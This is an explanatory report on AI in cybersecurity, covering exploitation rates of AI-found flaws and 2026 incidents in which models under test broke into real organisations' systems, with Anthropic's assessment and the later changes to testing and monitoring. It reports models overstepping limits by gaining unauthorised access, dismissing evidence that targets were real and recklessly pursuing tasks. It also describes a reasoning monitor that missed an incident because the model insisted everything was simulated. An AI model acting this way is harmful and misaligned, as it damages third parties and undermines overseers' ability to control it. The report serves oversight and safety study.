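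Flaws found with AI don't seem unusually attractive to attackers. Garrity could confirm that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%, which is close to the share for flaws overall. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.8% to 2.2%. In July, a VulnCheck researcher concluded that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

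These figures are good evidence against the fear that attackers will quickly exploit most of what AI finds. They are much weaker evidence of how attackers use AI themselves. The 1,061 flaws are ones that people found with AI and then disclosed. A flaw that attackers find with AI and keep secret doesn't appear in the catalogue unless someone else discovers it or catches them using it. Attackers could also use AI to exploit a flaw that someone found without AI. Garrity warns that evidence of exploitation often surfaces long after publication, so recent figures will probably rise.

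Counts of exploited flaws also leave out how many victims each flaw had. Attackers can use one flaw against thousands of organisations, or use none and rely on deception and stolen credentials, as they did in much of the $6.3 billion Binance theft. A count of exploited flaws would be a poor measure of that attack.

### Models that reached real systems during tests

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that models under test had broken into real organisations' systems. OpenAI was first, disclosing the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Meta and Google confirmed similar cases, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and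 The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (September 2026).

The fullest account is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, from September 2026, which adds a fourth incident that the company's first search had missed. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The models ran without cyber safeguards and were wrongly told in their instructions that they had no internet access. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

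The incidents show that the skills models display in tests also work on some real systems, which nobody designed to be solvable. They are weak evidence about well-defended targets, since most of that summer's break-ins relied on basic weaknesses such as exposed credentials. They also don't give a success rate. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 runs in which a model might have reached the internet, but most of them presumably included no attempt on an outside system.

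The incidents also gave evidence about the models' propensities, which capability tests don't measure. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that the real targets were part of a simulation. By September it thought this assessment had relied too much on the models' own statements. It concluded that the models had been biased towards dismissing evidence that the targets were real, and reckless in pursuing their tasks, but it found no attempt at concealment.

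Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5. When it re-ran parts of that incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulation of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. An unreleased research model stopped its real attack after identifying the target as real, but it continued in most of the re-runs.

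Some commentators blame the people running such tests. Woodward and Rogoyski object to descriptions of OpenAI's models as having "gone rogue", because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test properly. McKerchar also sees the OpenAI case as more about containment than about an attacker, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented its own incidents. But isolation sometimes fails, and the damage then depends on whether the model stops. The re-runs with Mythos 5 suggest that better instructions and clearer signs would not always have been enough.

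Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asks whether such disclosures are partly marketing, since admitting that a model broke into real systems also advertises its capability. The September assessment is harder to explain as marketing. In it, Anthropic corrected its earlier account and admitted that its pre-release checks had not warned of misbehaviour this serious. Anthropic also gave METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

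### Changes in testing

AISI's own incident also involved Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI reported the incident on 4 August and had deliberately given the model internet access. AISI paused its testing in August. On 1 October it announced the security changes it had made, and it then resumed most tests. It followed this on 23 October with a study of why the model had acted as it did.

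Anthropic hardened its test environments and set requirements for partners that test unreleased models without safeguards. It also checked whether its monitoring would have caught the earlier incidents. New monitors that can block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably. But monitors that examine a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model repeatedly stated that everything was simulated and the monitor treated these statements as true. Monitoring therefore shouldn't depend only on the model's account of what it is doing.

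The voluntary US practices of October 2026 address several of these failures. NIST, NSA and CISA advise testers to tell agents clearly what is in scope for a task, which none of the instructions in Anthropic's four incidents did. The agencies also recommend limiting network access to an approved list where possible, and designing security controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. In Anthropic's four incidents, a single misconfiguration was enough to expose real systems.

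The agencies also ask organisations to run drills and to set criteria for recognising "near-misses", events that could easily have become control incidents. After an incident, they ask organisations to notify the government and share information publicly. If organisations did this consistently, researchers would have a more representative record than the cases companies choose to disclose. But the practices are voluntary, so companies can still decide what to report.
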